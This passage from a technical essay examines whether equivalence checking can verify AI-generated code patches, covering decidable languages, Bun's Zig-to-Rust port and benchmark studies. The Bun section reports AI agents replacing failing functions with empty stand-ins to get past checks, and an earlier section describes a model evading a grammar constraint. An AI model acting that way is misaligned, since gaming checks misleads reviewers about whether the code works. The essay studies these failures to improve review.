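A model's coding habits can therefore matter more than what the language can express, and larger models aren't always better at breaking those habits when tokens are blocked. Further training helps somewhat. Training Qwen-2.5-32B to write programs that the type checker accepts raised its constrained HumanEval score from 72.3% to 77.6%, still below the 82.0% it reached without the constraint. For strong agents, checking the program and asking again seems better, because the agent can use the error to plan a different program. Constrained decoding is more useful for small models.

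Neither feedback nor a stronger model can help with tasks that the language can't express. The puzzle languages can all express any computation, but a language with decidable equality can't. Even mild restrictions exclude many tasks. In another experiment, Nagy and colleagues used a subset of TypeScript without arrays or strings, and only 72 of 809 small programming tasks fitted into it. The subset still had loops and recursion, so equality in it is also undecidable.

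### Calls to outside code

Foreign-function calls, which run code written in another language, would let FP cover more tasks, but they can make equality undecidable. If FP had a function that runs any given piece of Python, every Python program could be written as an FP program with a single call. A procedure that decided equality for this version of FP would then also decide it for Python, which is impossible.

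The checker could instead treat each outside function as an unknown symbol. GKAT treats its actions this way, but FP's laws, unlike GKAT's, can change how often functions run or in what order. In the law [f, g]∘h ≡ [f∘h, g∘h], suppose f and g are id and h is an outside function that issues the next ticket number. The left side calls h once and might return ⟨5, 5⟩, while the right side calls it twice and would return ⟨5, 6⟩. If h charged a credit card, the right side would charge it twice. The law 1∘[f, g] ≡ f could also remove a call to g that was supposed to write to a log.

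ChopChop also assumes that no named function has side effects. One of its tasks averages the positive numbers in a list, filtering the list once for the sum and again for the count. A natural rewrite filters it once, which is safe only because filtering has no side effects.

The guarantee can still hold for programs that call outside code if someone specifies exactly what each outside function does. Kim and colleagues' system uses such specifications in its proofs to handle calls to library functions such as `sort`. It also records every interaction with the outside world, so a translation that writes to a file twice instead of once fails the check. But the proof depends on the specifications being correct, so a person has to make sure that the real library matches them.

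A model would probably get around the language's restrictions whenever it could. ChopChop's grammar allowed function calls with any names, and when nothing else restricted CodeLlama-7B, it wrote an English sentence that the parser accepted as a series of function calls. Similarly, if the restricted language included a function that runs Python, a model that prefers Python could put its code inside a call to that function, and the program would still satisfy the grammar. The tool would have to send every program that calls an outside function without a specification to a human reviewer.

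## Matching a generated patch to a reviewed program

The fourth premise is that a reviewed program exists for the generated one to match. An equality check needs two programs, and it can only extend an existing review from one to the other. The old version of the code is the obvious program to compare against when a patch should preserve the program's behavior, but it is the wrong one when the patch has to change that behavior.

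### Five kinds of patch

Suppose that an online shop adds 5 for shipping to small orders. A human has reviewed this function, which takes a list of prices in whole numbers:

```python
def cost(prices):
    if sum(prices) > 50:
        return sum(prices)
    return sum(prices) + 5
```

A refactoring reorganises code without changing its behaviour. For example, an AI might move the shipping rule into a function of its own:

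```python
def shipping(total):
    return 0 if total > 50 else 5

def cost(prices):
    return sum(prices) + shipping(sum(prices))
```

The old version is a full match, since both versions add nothing to totals above 50 and 5 to all others.

An optimisation has the same match. The reviewed function adds up the list more than once, and a faster one does so only once. In FP, with over50 as the test, the two programs are

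```
reviewed     over50∘/+ → /+; (bu + 5)∘/+
generated    (over50 → id; bu + 5)∘/+
```

Applying Backus's law (p → f; g)∘h ≡ p∘h → f∘h; g∘h to the generated program gives the reviewed one, except that one has id∘/+ where the other has /+. These two expressions are equivalent.

A port, which is a program rewritten in another language, can also be matched to the original, but the checker has to handle both languages. JavaScript can add up the list with `prices.reduce((a, b) => a + b)`, but this fails on an empty list, for which Python's `sum` returns 0. Adding a starting value, as in `prices.reduce((a, b) => a + b, 0)`, fixes this. The port then matches as long as no total goes beyond 2⁵³, where JavaScript starts to round whole numbers.

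Suppose the shop's website promises free shipping on orders of 50 or more. The reviewed function charges 55 for an order of exactly 50, and so do all three new versions. A checker would correctly report that the new versions match the reviewed function, because matching means behaving the same way, bugs included.

The bug fix is to replace `>` with `>=`. If the fixed function were equal to the old one, the bug would still be there, so a proof of equality would show that the fix had failed. The useful claim is that nothing changes except for orders that add up to 50. This is still a claim about equality. If e tests whether an order adds up to 50, the claim is

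```
(e → 0̄; old) ≡ (e → 0̄; new)
```

Both sides give 0 on the exempt orders, which hides any difference there. So if a language has conditions and decidable equality, a machine can also decide claims of this form, provided that the test e can be written in the language. The reviewer has to read e and check what the new program does on the orders e covers, but not on the others.

The reviewer could also use the exception to write a program that matches the patch. The program `e → /+; old` charges no shipping if the order adds up to 50 and otherwise does what the old program did. Once a human has approved this program, a machine can prove that the tidier version with `>=` is equal to it.

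Finally, suppose the shop makes shipping free for members. The new function needs a second input, which says whether the customer is a member. For non-members, a checker can prove that the function's behaviour hasn't changed. For members, there is no reviewed behaviour to compare with, so somebody has to read the code. Splitting the patch reduces how much they have to read. The AI can first submit the refactoring above, which needs only an equality check, and then a second patch that changes `shipping` and the line that calls it. In a completely new program, there is no reviewed behaviour for any input, so the check saves no reading.

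### Checking only the part that changed

Most patches change small parts of large programs. In FP, a checker only has to compare the old part with the new one, because replacing a part with an equivalent one never changes what the whole program computes. For example, if g ≡ g′, then g:x and g′:x are the same object for every x, so applying f to either gives the same result, and f∘g ≡ f∘g′.

The result of each of the other functional forms also depends only on the objects its parts return, not on how the parts are written. For `while`, the argument applies to each iteration in turn. If the replaced part belongs to a recursive definition, the new definition has the same solutions as the old one, so the program still computes the same function. The same argument then applies to each enclosing form in turn, up to the whole program.

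For example, Backus's matrix program contains the inner product program IP. Anyone who proves that a faster program is equal to IP can replace IP with it in the matrix program without looking at the other parts.

This check is sufficient but sometimes stricter than necessary. Suppose that a model writes

```
Def IP′ ≡ (/+)∘(α(×∘[2, 1]))∘trans
```

which multiplies each pair in reverse order. IP and IP′ agree on every pair of lists of numbers, but not on three lists. For ⟨⟨1, 2⟩, ⟨3, 4⟩, ⟨5, 6⟩⟩, IP gives ⊥ because × doesn't accept three numbers, while IP′ drops the third list and gives 11. The matrix program only ever passes pairs to this part, so the two matrix programs are equal even though the parts aren't. To prove this, a checker would have to compare a larger piece of the program or use types that rule out a third list.

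In ordinary languages, two functions that return equal results may not be safely interchangeable. In Python, one function might return `sorted(xs)`, while another runs `xs.sort()` and returns `xs`. Both return the same sorted list, but the second also reorders the caller's list, which may break code elsewhere. The meaning of a piece of code can also depend on the code around it, as in the Django patch that called the wrong `format` function. A local check for such a language has to cover everything that could affect the rest of the program.

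### The port of Bun

The port of Bun, a toolkit for running and building JavaScript programs, shows what people do when they have a reference program but no equality checker. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Many of Bun's bugs came from memory-management mistakes that Rust's compiler can often detect. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated all 535,496 lines of Zig in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in 2025 and makes the model that did the work.

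The plan was to keep the Rust code as close to the Zig code as possible and tidy it up later. Three kinds of checks compared the two:

- **Tests.** Bun's tests are in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both versions. On Linux, there were 60,624 tests with about 1.39 million assertions. The new version had to pass all of them on every platform, and Sumner confirmed that none had been skipped.
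- **AI reviewers.** At least two separate instances of Claude reviewed each change. They saw only the change itself, without the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
- **Human reading.** Sumner read much of the code side by side with the original and checked that the AI reviewers were catching discrepancies. The patch added about a million lines, so he could not read everything closely.

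Passing so many tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the agents could see the tests and kept revising the code until it passed. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that evaluators should distinguish tests that guided the work from tests held back until the end. Bun had no held-back tests before the merge. At one point, when functions didn't compile, the agents replaced them with empty stand-ins, until Sumner changed the instructions for the reviewers.

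By July 2026, users and developers had found 19 regressions from the Zig version, and Sumner's team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always evaluates the argument of `assert`, but Rust removes `debug_assert!` and its argument from release builds. One such argument added a file to the list that Bun uses to update web pages during development. Release builds therefore skipped this step, and some updates failed.

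Another regression appeared only with unusually large inputs. Bun stores long file names in blocks, and the port used a placeholder block size of 64 instead of 2,048. This reduced the maximum number of names from 8.4 million to 270,272, a limit that some real projects exceed. The lower limit also exposed an off-by-one error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. An equality check would have caught the wrong block size but missed the copied error.

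The Rust version wasn't meant to behave exactly like the Zig version either. It fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version, including memory leaks. One test passed only if a configuration file with 25,000 nested tables produced an error, because the Zig version ran out of stack space on it. The Rust version needed less space and read the file, so it failed the test. An equality checker would also have reported this improvement as a difference.

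Sumner estimates that the port would have taken three engineers a year by hand, and says they would never have done it. For a project like this, 19 regressions may be acceptable. But passing the tests showed only equivalence modulo tests, and the remaining differences emerged later.

### Judging equality in ordinary languages

Other methods search for such differences before anyone uses the code. Differential fuzzing runs the old and new programs on many automatically generated inputs and compares the results. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used it in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to check rewrites by six models. They asked each model to write two new versions of each of 364 short Python programs, one faster and one simpler. They also told the models to return a program unchanged if they couldn't rewrite it safely.

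Dristi and Dwyer ran each program and its rewrite on 1,000 or 2,000 inputs and counted the rewrite as unequal if any result differed. They excluded rewrites that didn't compile or took too long, leaving 3,538 of 4,368. Of these, 26% were unequal. GPT-4o had the lowest rate, at 19%, and Codestral had the highest, at 35%. Rewrites meant to simplify a program were unequal about as often as those meant to speed it up.

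These models are old, so current ones may do much better. The finding about tests depends less on the models. Of the 933 unequal rewrites, 202 (nearly 22%) passed all the tests that came with the programs. Having more tests didn't help much. APPS, one of the three collections, has about 21 tests per program and MBPP has 3, but the APPS tests missed a similar share. Fuzzing can miss differences too, so the true number of unequal rewrites may be higher.

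Another method is to have an AI agent read both patches without running them. Ugare and Chandra gave agents a template that requires them to state what each patch changes and trace every relevant test through the code before giving a verdict. In the Django example, this led the agent to look up `format` and notice the crash.

The evaluation used 200 patches written by another AI system, half of which passed the project's tests. The agent had to predict whether each patch would give the same test results as the developers' own fix. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 93% of the time with the template and 87% without it. Measuring text similarity alone gave 73%.

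On 170 pairs chosen to be difficult, the template raised the agent's accuracy from 78% to 89% but almost tripled the number of steps. The agent still wrongly accepted 17% of the pairs that differed. Sometimes it stopped tracing the code too early, guessed what a library function did from its name, or noticed a difference and dismissed it as irrelevant. Even a perfect score would have established only equivalence modulo tests.

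A correct verdict can also rest on poor understanding. Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026), in *SCRBench*, generated 67,658 pairs of programs by applying one to five small changes to short Python programs. Some changes preserve behaviour, such as renaming a variable, and others alter it, such as swapping + and −. Each unequal pair contains exactly one change that alters behaviour. They tested five models on 4,500 pairs and asked up to three questions about each:

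| Question | Best model | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Are the programs equal? | 99.69% | 94.71% |
| If not, which kind of change is responsible? | 97.07% | 54.44% |

The third question was which changes had been made, and in what order. The best model answered it correctly for 39.27% of pairs, and no model got above 1.11% for pairs with five changes. This question matters less than the second, because a reviewer doesn't need the whole history of a patch but will want to know why two programs differ.

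One small model, GPT-4.1-nano, nearly always answered "not equal", so it correctly labelled 99.33% of the unequal pairs but only 11.64% of the equal ones. As a filter for code review, it would be fairly safe but almost useless, because it would also reject most equivalent patches. The near-perfect scores of the best models are more impressive, but the programs are very short and the changes come from a list of only nine, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the models would judge a patch to a large codebase.

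### Comparing bug fixes with an accepted fix

For a bug fix, the old program is only a partial match, but sometimes people have already accepted another fix. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) studied this situation in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, using SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. They examined 877 patches by three AI tools that had passed the benchmark's tests for 500 of these problems.

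The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed along with their fix. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran the projects' other tests too, between 7% and 8% of each tool's patches failed. They then had a language model write tests designed to pass with either the generated patch or the accepted fix and fail with the other. They found that 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the accepted fix.

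One of these patches was for SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. SymPy doesn't allow points with imaginary coordinates, but a bug made it reject ordinary points too whenever automatic evaluation was off. The faulty check asked for the imaginary part of each coordinate, and without evaluation Python treated even an imaginary part of 0 as true. The three versions behave like this when evaluation is off:

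| Point | Old version | Accepted fix | AI's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | Error | Accepted | Accepted |
| (i, 1) | Error | Error | Accepted |

The AI's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates when evaluation was off. It passed the tests because none of them covered that combination. A partial comparison with the old version would have exposed the mistake, even without the accepted fix. The patch should have changed behavior only for ordinary points with evaluation off, but it also changed the behavior for the point (i, 1).

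Mistakes of this kind seem common. Wang, Pradel and Liu examined 77 of the 260 patches by hand. In 21, the difference came from an extra change the AI had made, and in only 4 from something it had left out. Checking a claim about what stays the same is well suited to finding unwanted extra changes.

But a difference isn't always an error. Of the 77 patches, 22 were clearly wrong, 4 were correct, and 51 remained uncertain, often because the description of the problem didn't say what should happen. Two programmers might handle an invalid input differently without either being wrong. If reviewers accepted only patches equal to a known fix, they would have to read the rest, including some that were fine. Wu and colleagues also distinguish differences from errors, and they warn against comparing text because, in a study of 177 patches that people had judged correct, 45 had different code from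 the developers' version.

### Letting the model supply the proof

None of these methods can prove that two programs in an ordinary language are equal. As with FP's laws, undecidability means that a search for a proof isn't guaranteed to succeed, but a model can still find a proof for a particular pair. A simple program can then check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding it.

If both programs have loops, the proof needs a loop invariant that relates their variables. One version of `total` adds 2x to s in each round, while the other adds x to t and doubles t after the loop, so the invariant is s = 2t. A checker only needs to verify that the invariant holds at the start, that every round preserves it, and that both loops run once per element.

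*Assessing LLM Program Reasoning through Equivalence Proofs* (Wang, Miltner and Chen, 2026) introduces a text format for equivalence proofs. Each claim names a piece of each program, a relation before the pieces run, and a relation after they finish. If the first relation holds, the two pieces must either both run forever or both finish with the second relation true. Two claims about successive pieces can be joined only if the relation after the first implies the relation required before the second.

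Their main example shows why prose isn't enough. The program draws a row of pixels from the Mandelbrot set by repeatedly updating two numbers, x and y, for each pixel. The faster version stores x² and y² for reuse and computes 2xy as (x + y)² − x² − y². It also resets x and y at the start of each new pixel, while the original resets them at the end of the previous pixel.

GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both correctly concluded that the programs are equal and gave plausible reasons. But Opus 5.5 also wrote, incorrectly, that x and y always have the same values in both programs at the top of the outer loop. In one run, the original has reset them to (0, 0) by the second pixel, while the faster version still holds (5, 0). A correct proof has to treat the first pixel, the gap between pixels and the end of the row as separate cases. When Opus 5.5 had to use the proof format, it found the relation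 between the variables in these cases and produced an 87-step proof that passed every check.

### How often the proofs succeed

Wang, Miltner and Chen tested five models on 200 pairs of equal programs, 100 in each of two small languages. Both languages have whole numbers, assignments, `if` and `while`, but no lists or functions. Both replace symbols such as + with unusual ones to make familiar habits less useful. One also reverses conditions, so a `while` loop runs as long as its condition is false. A typical pair contains 42 statements in total.

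A model can leave a claim unproved by marking it as an assumption, and a solver then tries to confirm it. These are the results for the first attempt:

| Model | Correct verdict in prose | Accepted proof | Statements covered by assumptions in accepted proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 100% | 94% | 16.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 91% | 54.5% | 29.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 86.5% | 53% | 77.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 78.5% | 40.5% | 93.9% |
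| Qwen3.8-27B | 97% | 40% | 94.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B nearly always identified the programs as equal but could rarely prove it. Many failures were trivial, such as formatting errors. In a second experiment, the checker reported which steps had failed, and the models could revise a proof twice. They could also try to prove claims they had first left as assumptions. These changes raised the share of accepted proofs from 56.4% to about 80% overall, and to more than 97% for GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus 5.5.

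The last column of the table shows that in 50 of Qwen3.8-27B's 80 accepted proofs, the model derived nothing about any statement and left all the work to the solver. The solver checks assumptions with 16-bit numbers and follows loops for only 10 to 80 rounds. If it can't decide a claim, it may retry with starting values between −7 and 7. An accepted proof may therefore fail for larger numbers or longer loops. Even proofs without assumptions rely on the solver for the implications that connect their steps.

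The choice of programs also favours the method, because the researchers kept only pairs that the solver had already found equal within similar limits. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models can prove equalities that the solver can't. For code review, a stricter checker would be better, such as Rocq, the proof checker that Kim and colleagues used for translations from C to Rust.

Asking a model to check the proof instead would make the check unreliable, because models sometimes accept false claims. When Wang, Miltner and Chen gave the models individual claims from their own proofs, the models accepted 27 of the 411 claims that the solver had refuted. They agreed with the solver almost 99% of the time overall, but nearly all of the claims were true.

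### Restricting the language or asking for a proof

In a restricted language where program equivalence is decidable, a checker can always determine whether two programs are equivalent, given enough time. Supplied proofs do not guarantee an answer for every pair, but they can cover programs with general loops and arithmetic. Both methods need a reviewed program to match, a correct checker, and a correct definition of the language. That definition is much longer for a language such as Rust than for FP, and easier to get wrong.

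The two methods also fail differently. If a decision procedure doesn't find two programs equal, it has proved that they differ, and it can often give an input for which their outputs differ. The reviewer can then decide whether the difference is intended. If a model fails to supply a proof, the programs may still be equal, and a human would have to read the patch. In the experiment with feedback, 203 of 1,000 attempts ended without an accepted proof, although every pair was equal.

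Restricting the language burdens everyone who uses it, even before any patch is checked. Some tasks don't fit, models may write worse code, and existing programs need translating. With supplied proofs, most of the cost is per patch, and whoever generates the patch pays it. At list prices, the experiment cost $239 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $1,321 for Opus 5.5, or about $1.20 and $6.60 per pair, including some other tasks. Larger programs would cost more, and each language also needs its own checker.

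The two approaches can work together, because a restricted language can make supplied proofs simpler even if equivalence between its programs is undecidable. In FP, the proof that the faster version of `cost` is correct applies one law and removes id. A checker can verify this proof by matching symbols, without a solver, and can then substitute the faster version in any larger FP program.

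## Where real software exceeds a decidable language

The fifth premise is that equality in the language carries over to the software that runs. An FP program takes one object and returns another, whereas most software also keeps records and exchanges messages with other machines. Backus said FP's main limitation is that it is not "history sensitive", meaning that one program can't affect what a later one does. His lecture sketches two extensions to make FP useful in practice, and both make equality harder to decide.

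### Programs as data

In the first extension, FFP (formal functional programming), objects can stand for programs. The atom TL stands for the function tl, and the sequence ⟨COMP, ID, TL⟩ stands for id∘tl. The first element of a sequence names a functional form, and the others are its parameters. To apply a sequence to y, the system applies the function named by the first element to a pair that contains the whole sequence and y. Programmers can therefore create a functional form, which FP doesn't allow, by defining an ordinary function:

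```
Def CONST ≡ 2∘1

⟨CONST, 7⟩:y  =  (2∘1):⟨⟨CONST, 7⟩, y⟩  =  2:⟨CONST, 7⟩  =  7
```

FFP also has a function called apply, which takes a program and an input and runs the program on the input. Banning `while` and recursive definitions then no longer prevents endless loops. The one-element sequence ⟨APPLY⟩ is already an endless loop:

```
⟨APPLY⟩:y  →  apply:⟨⟨APPLY⟩, y⟩  →  ⟨APPLY⟩:y  →  ...
```

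The same method can run the earlier Turing machine, with its functions running and step:

```
Def RUN ≡ running∘2 → apply∘[1, step∘2]; 2
```

RUN isn't defined in terms of itself, but ⟨RUN⟩ passes itself along as an argument and repeats step until the machine halts. Equality in FFP is therefore undecidable even without recursive definitions.

FFP also allows a program's meaning to change when one part is replaced with an equal part. Suppose a programmer defines SIZE as length∘2∘1. Then ⟨SIZE, f⟩ returns the length of the object that stands for f. TL and ⟨COMP, ID, TL⟩ stand for equal programs, but ⟨SIZE, TL⟩ returns ⊥, because TL is an atom and has no length, while ⟨SIZE, ⟨COMP, ID, TL⟩⟩ returns 3. Backus expected most FFP programmers to keep to a fixed set of forms so that they could still use the laws. A checker could require this.

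### One change of state per request

Backus's second extension, the applicative state transition (AST) system, adds memory. Its state is a sequence of named cells, which hold data and function definitions. When an input arrives, the machine applies one of these functions, called SYSTEM, to the input and gets an output and a new state. The state never changes during a computation, so the laws of the algebra still apply between one input and the next.

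If two versions of SYSTEM are equal and start in the same state, they give the same output and the same new state for the first input. They therefore also agree on the second input and every later one. One equality check on a single step is enough for a reviewer to know that the two versions will behave the same for as long as the service runs.

The check can still reject harmless changes. Two versions might behave differently only in states the service never reaches, or one might store an extra field that never affects the output. To accept such a change, a checker needs a statement of how the old and new states correspond, much like a loop invariant.

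No algorithm can find out in every case whether two such systems always give the same outputs, even if equality of their steps is decidable. The Turing machine's step function only compares single symbols and moves one symbol between two lists, so it is a regular list function. In these two systems, SYSTEM receives a pair of an input and a state:

```
Def tick ≡ running∘2 → [F̄, step∘2]; [T̄, 2]
Def idle ≡ [F̄, 2]
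```

On each input, `tick` runs the machine for one more step. It outputs F until the machine halts, and then it outputs T. The other system always outputs F, so a user can tell the two apart only if the machine halts. *Self-Reproducing Coins as Universal Turing Machine* (2018) uses the same idea on a blockchain, a shared ledger of transactions, to build a universal Turing machine out of many linked transactions, none of which contains an unbounded loop.

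In an AST system, an input can also replace definitions, including that of SYSTEM, and earlier proofs may then no longer apply. Backus's example is a small service that maintains a file and runs users' programs. When a user's program produces a new state, a function called system-check compares it with the old state and can refuse it. An equality check would fit well here, because it could accept new definitions that are equal to the old ones and send the rest to a person.

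### What ordinary programs need

Most programs remember things between calls, as this one does:

```python
count = 0

def next_ticket():
    global count
    count = count + 1
    return count
```

Two calls return 1 and then 2, so this isn't a function in FP's sense. A checker can model it exactly by making the stored value an input and an output:

```python
def next_ticket(count):
    return count + 1, count + 1
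```

Input from outside works the same way. A program that needs the date can receive it as an argument instead of reading the clock. If each question to a user depends on the previous answer, every answer starts a new step, as in an AST system.

Concurrency is harder. Suppose that two requests to withdraw 80 reach an account with a balance of 100, and separate threads run this code:

```python
if balance >= amount:
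    balance = balance - amount
```

Both threads may pass the test before either subtracts, and the balance can then end at −60. Programs that are equal when they run alone may also differ when they share data. Adding 2 is equal to adding 1 twice, but another thread might read the number between the two additions. A checker can try every order of events if it limits the number of steps, but two threads with ten steps each allow 184,756 orders. Without a limit, it has to compare programs with several possible outputs, and their equality is undecidable even for very simple machines. It is usually better to keep concurrency outside the checked code, with a queue or a database lock that lets through one request at a time.

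Unbounded recursion appears wherever data can nest to any depth, such as replies to replies on a website:

```python
def depth(comment):
    return 1 + max((depth(r) for r in comment.replies), default=0)
```

The list languages with decidable equality require types of fixed depth, so they can't express this function for all discussions. But if the site refuses replies deeper than level 20, the recursion unrolls into 20 nested passes, and a check of the unrolled program covers every discussion that can occur. The running software has to enforce this limit, because if it is only an assumption in the check, a deeper discussion could expose a difference.

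As in GPU kernels, regrouping a sum of floating-point numbers can change the result:

```python
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3    # 0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)    # 0.6
```

FP's insert starts from the right and a typical Python loop starts from the left, so translating /+ into such a loop can change the last digit of a floating-point sum, because rounding depends on the order of addition. The two versions of `total` also give different results on the list [1e308, -1e308]. The version that adds first returns 0, while the version that doubles first overflows to infinity and minus infinity and returns "not a number". For programs without loops, a solver can model the rounding bit by bit, but this is slow. Programs that handle money can avoid the problem by counting cents in whole numbers.

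Third-party libraries raise a different problem:

```python
day = parse_date("03/04/2026")
```

The date `03/04` could mean 3 April or 4 March. If `parse_date` has no side effects and always gives the same answer for the same text, a checker can treat it as an unknown symbol, and a proof that two programs are equal still holds after the library is upgraded. But the human review may no longer be valid, because if the new version swaps days and months, the reviewed and generated programs are both wrong even though they are still equal.

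Some programs load code while they run:

```python
exec(download("pricing_rule.py"))
```

A check before release can't cover this line, because nobody knows yet what the downloaded file will contain. If the rules are written in a decidable language such as Cedar, the software can check each new rule when it arrives, but arbitrary Python has to stay outside the checked part of the program.

### What equal results leave out

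Two equal programs can differ enormously in speed. Both of these test whether any name occurs twice in a list:

```python
def repeated(names):
    return any(a == b for i, a in enumerate(names) for b in names[:i])

def repeated(names):
    return len(set(names)) < len(names)
```

For a million different names, the first makes about 500 billion comparisons, while the second adds each name to a set once. An equality check would let a generated program replace the fast version with the slow one, which could bring down a website. Replacing code with an equivalent program can also make it faster. *Computing Summaries of String Loops in C for Better Testing and Refactoring* (Kapus, Ish-Shalom and colleagues, 2019) replaced loops with short equivalent programs, some of which ran significantly faster.

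Memory use can differ just as much. Backus said his matrix multiplication program inherently wastes space on conventional computers, and he left efficiency outside the scope of his lecture. A machine that follows the program literally stores every pairing of a row with a column, which takes 2 billion numbers for two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices.

A restricted language can make a program's cost easier to predict, but this takes a separate analysis. Clarity is a language for smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often handle money. According to the documentation of Stacks, the blockchain that uses it, Clarity is not Turing complete, so a tool can calculate the cost of a call before it runs, and the call can't exhaust its prepaid budget partway through. The documentation calls Clarity "decidable" because costs can be calculated in advance, which doesn't mean that equality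 of Clarity programs is decidable.

Running time can also reveal secrets. Here is a simple password check:

```python
def matches(guess, password):
    if len(guess) != len(password):
        return False
    for a, b in zip(guess, password):
        if a != b:
            return False
    return True
```

The loop stops at the first wrong letter, so a guess with more correct letters at the start takes slightly longer. An attacker who can measure this can find the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lowercase letters, that takes at most 208 guesses instead of up to 209 billion, if the measurements are perfect. A safer version always compares every letter. The two versions always return the same result, so a model could replace the safe one with the leaky one and pass the check.

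Finally, a proof about source code assumes that the compiler and the runtime follow the language's definition. A compiler bug might affect only one of two equal programs. Runtime limits can also make equal programs behave differently. By default, Python stops a function that calls itself about 1,000 levels deep, so a recursive program that counts the elements of a list fails on a list of 10,000, while a loop succeeds. Kim and colleagues reduced the risk from compiler bugs by comparing the intermediate code that the C and Rust compilers produced. Their proofs therefore don't depend on the first stage of compilation, though they still depend on the later ones.

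### How much existing code fits

Several studies have measured how many loops programmers could replace with operators like those of FP. *Crossing the Gap from Imperative to Functional Programming through Refactoring* (Gyori, Franklin and colleagues, 2013) describes a tool that turns Java loops into chains of operations such as `map` and `filter`. In nine open-source projects, the tool converted 1,709 of the 4,402 loops of the kind it handles, or 39%.

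This figure overstates how many loops fit FP in one way, because 1,557 of the converted loops end in `forEach`, which can run any code on each element, including code with side effects. It understates the number in another, because some loops were ruled out by a limit of the Java library rather than of functional programming. The most common obstacle, which affected 1,574 loops, was that they didn't run over a Java collection. Many of these ran over arrays, which lacked the method the tool needed. Other obstacles were more fundamental. For example, 974 loops used an outside variable whose value changes.

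Mariano, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Demystifying Loops in Smart Contracts*, studied 22,685 contracts in Solidity, the most popular language for smart contracts. About one in five had a loop, and a typical loop body was two lines long. They designed a small language with versions of map, fold and zip (which combines two collections element by element) and used a tool to search for an equivalent in that language, called a summary, for each of 1,220 loops. The tool found summaries for at least 56% of the loops, and 81% of these summaries passed a check for equality with the original, which is about 45% of all the loops tested. The check covered only inputs up to a certain size.

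The true share may be higher, because the search sometimes ran out of time or missed a summary that existed. But some loops did not fit the language at all, including one that performs a binary search and one that inserts a new entry into a list of the top ten winners. Even loops that do fit may not have decidable equality, since the decidable list languages mostly exclude fold.

Many contracts have no loops. HackerNoon's *Should Smart Contracts Be Non-Turing Complete* reports on another study, which found for-loops in 24.8% of 53,575 contracts and recursion in 3.6%. Solidity's numbers have a fixed size, so equivalence is decidable in principle for a single call without loops, if the checker also knows the code of any other contracts it calls. This doesn't extend to long series of calls, because a Turing machine can be built from transactions.

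Kapus and colleagues looked for a much narrower kind of loop, one that only scans a string and returns a position in it. They started with 7,423 loops from 13 open-source C programs, including Bash and Git, and kept 115. They found short equivalents for 77 of these, which is two thirds of the suitable loops and 1% of all the loops. Many of the other loops might fit a different decidable language.

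Their proof of equality checks only strings of up to two letters, which is enough to prove equality for strings of every length. This works because the loops keep no record of the letters they have read and treat every letter after the first in the same way. If a loop and its replacement first differ at the fiftieth letter of some string, for example, they also differ on the two-letter string made of its first and fiftieth letters. Kapus and colleagues confirmed that 85 of the 115 loops meet the conditions for this argument.

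The programmers in all three studies weren't trying to stay within a restricted language. A model instructed to do so could write some of the remaining loops differently, so these percentages could be higher for new code.

### A service with a decidable core

A practical design would put the rules in a decidable language and leave everything else in an ordinary outer program. Take a theatre that refunds tickets. Customers get the full price back up to seven days before the show, half the price after that, and nothing once the day of the show has passed. The core, which is the part in the decidable language, makes this decision. It is written here in Python, with prices in cents and dates as day numbers:

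```python
def decide(paid, show, refunded, today):
    days = show - today
    if refunded or days < 0:
        return refunded, 0
    if days >= 7:
        return True, paid
    return True, paid // 2
```

The function returns the ticket's new status and the amount to pay. The outer program does the rest:

```python
def handle(ticket_id):
    with db.lock(ticket_id):
        t = db.load(ticket_id)
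        t.refunded, amount = decide(t.paid, t.show, t.refunded, clock.today())
        db.save(t)
        bank.pay(t.owner, amount)
```

This follows the pattern of an AST system. The core receives the old state and returns an output and a new state, and the lock allows only one request per ticket at a time.

Suppose a model rewrites the core like this:

```python
def decide(paid, show, refunded, today):
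    days = show - today
    share = 2 if days >= 7 else 1 if days >= 0 else 0
    if refunded:
        share = 0
    return refunded or share > 0, paid * share // 2
```

A solver for linear arithmetic can show that the two versions are equal. `share` can only be 0, 1 or 2, so the solver can treat each case separately without multiplying two unknown numbers. Halving is also linear, because `paid // 2` is the whole number q for which `paid` is either 2q or 2q + 1. If the core used 32-bit integers, the solver would report a difference for prices above 1,073,741,823 cents, where doubling overflows. The outer program could then reject those prices, so the solver could exclude them from the comparison.

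The core can also transform data. For example, it might take the day's tickets and return the ticket numbers of those that were refunded. This is a filter followed by a map, so it is a regular list function.

The equality check covers some changes to this service but not others:

| Change | What the check covers | What a person reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite `decide` without changing the rules | All results | Nothing about the results |
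| Require 14 days for a full refund | All other cases | Tickets with 7 to 13 days to go |
| Pay before saving the ticket | Nothing | The new order |
| Take the date from another time zone | Nothing | Requests near midnight |
| Upgrade the database library | Nothing | The upgrade |

The order of saving and paying matters if the server crashes between them. If the server pays first, the customer has the money but the ticket still counts as unrefunded, so they can claim again. The customer may get nothing if it saves first. Both orders use the same core, so an equality check on the core can't detect a switch from one to the other. The time zone can matter too, because near midnight it can change the number of days from 7 to 6 and halve the refund, although `decide` works as before.

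The check can cover more decisions if the theatre moves them into the core. For example, `decide` could return a list of actions, such as "save" followed by "pay", which the outer program carries out in order. If a model then swapped the two, the check would report a difference. A person would still have to make sure the outer program follows the list and recovers properly from a crash.
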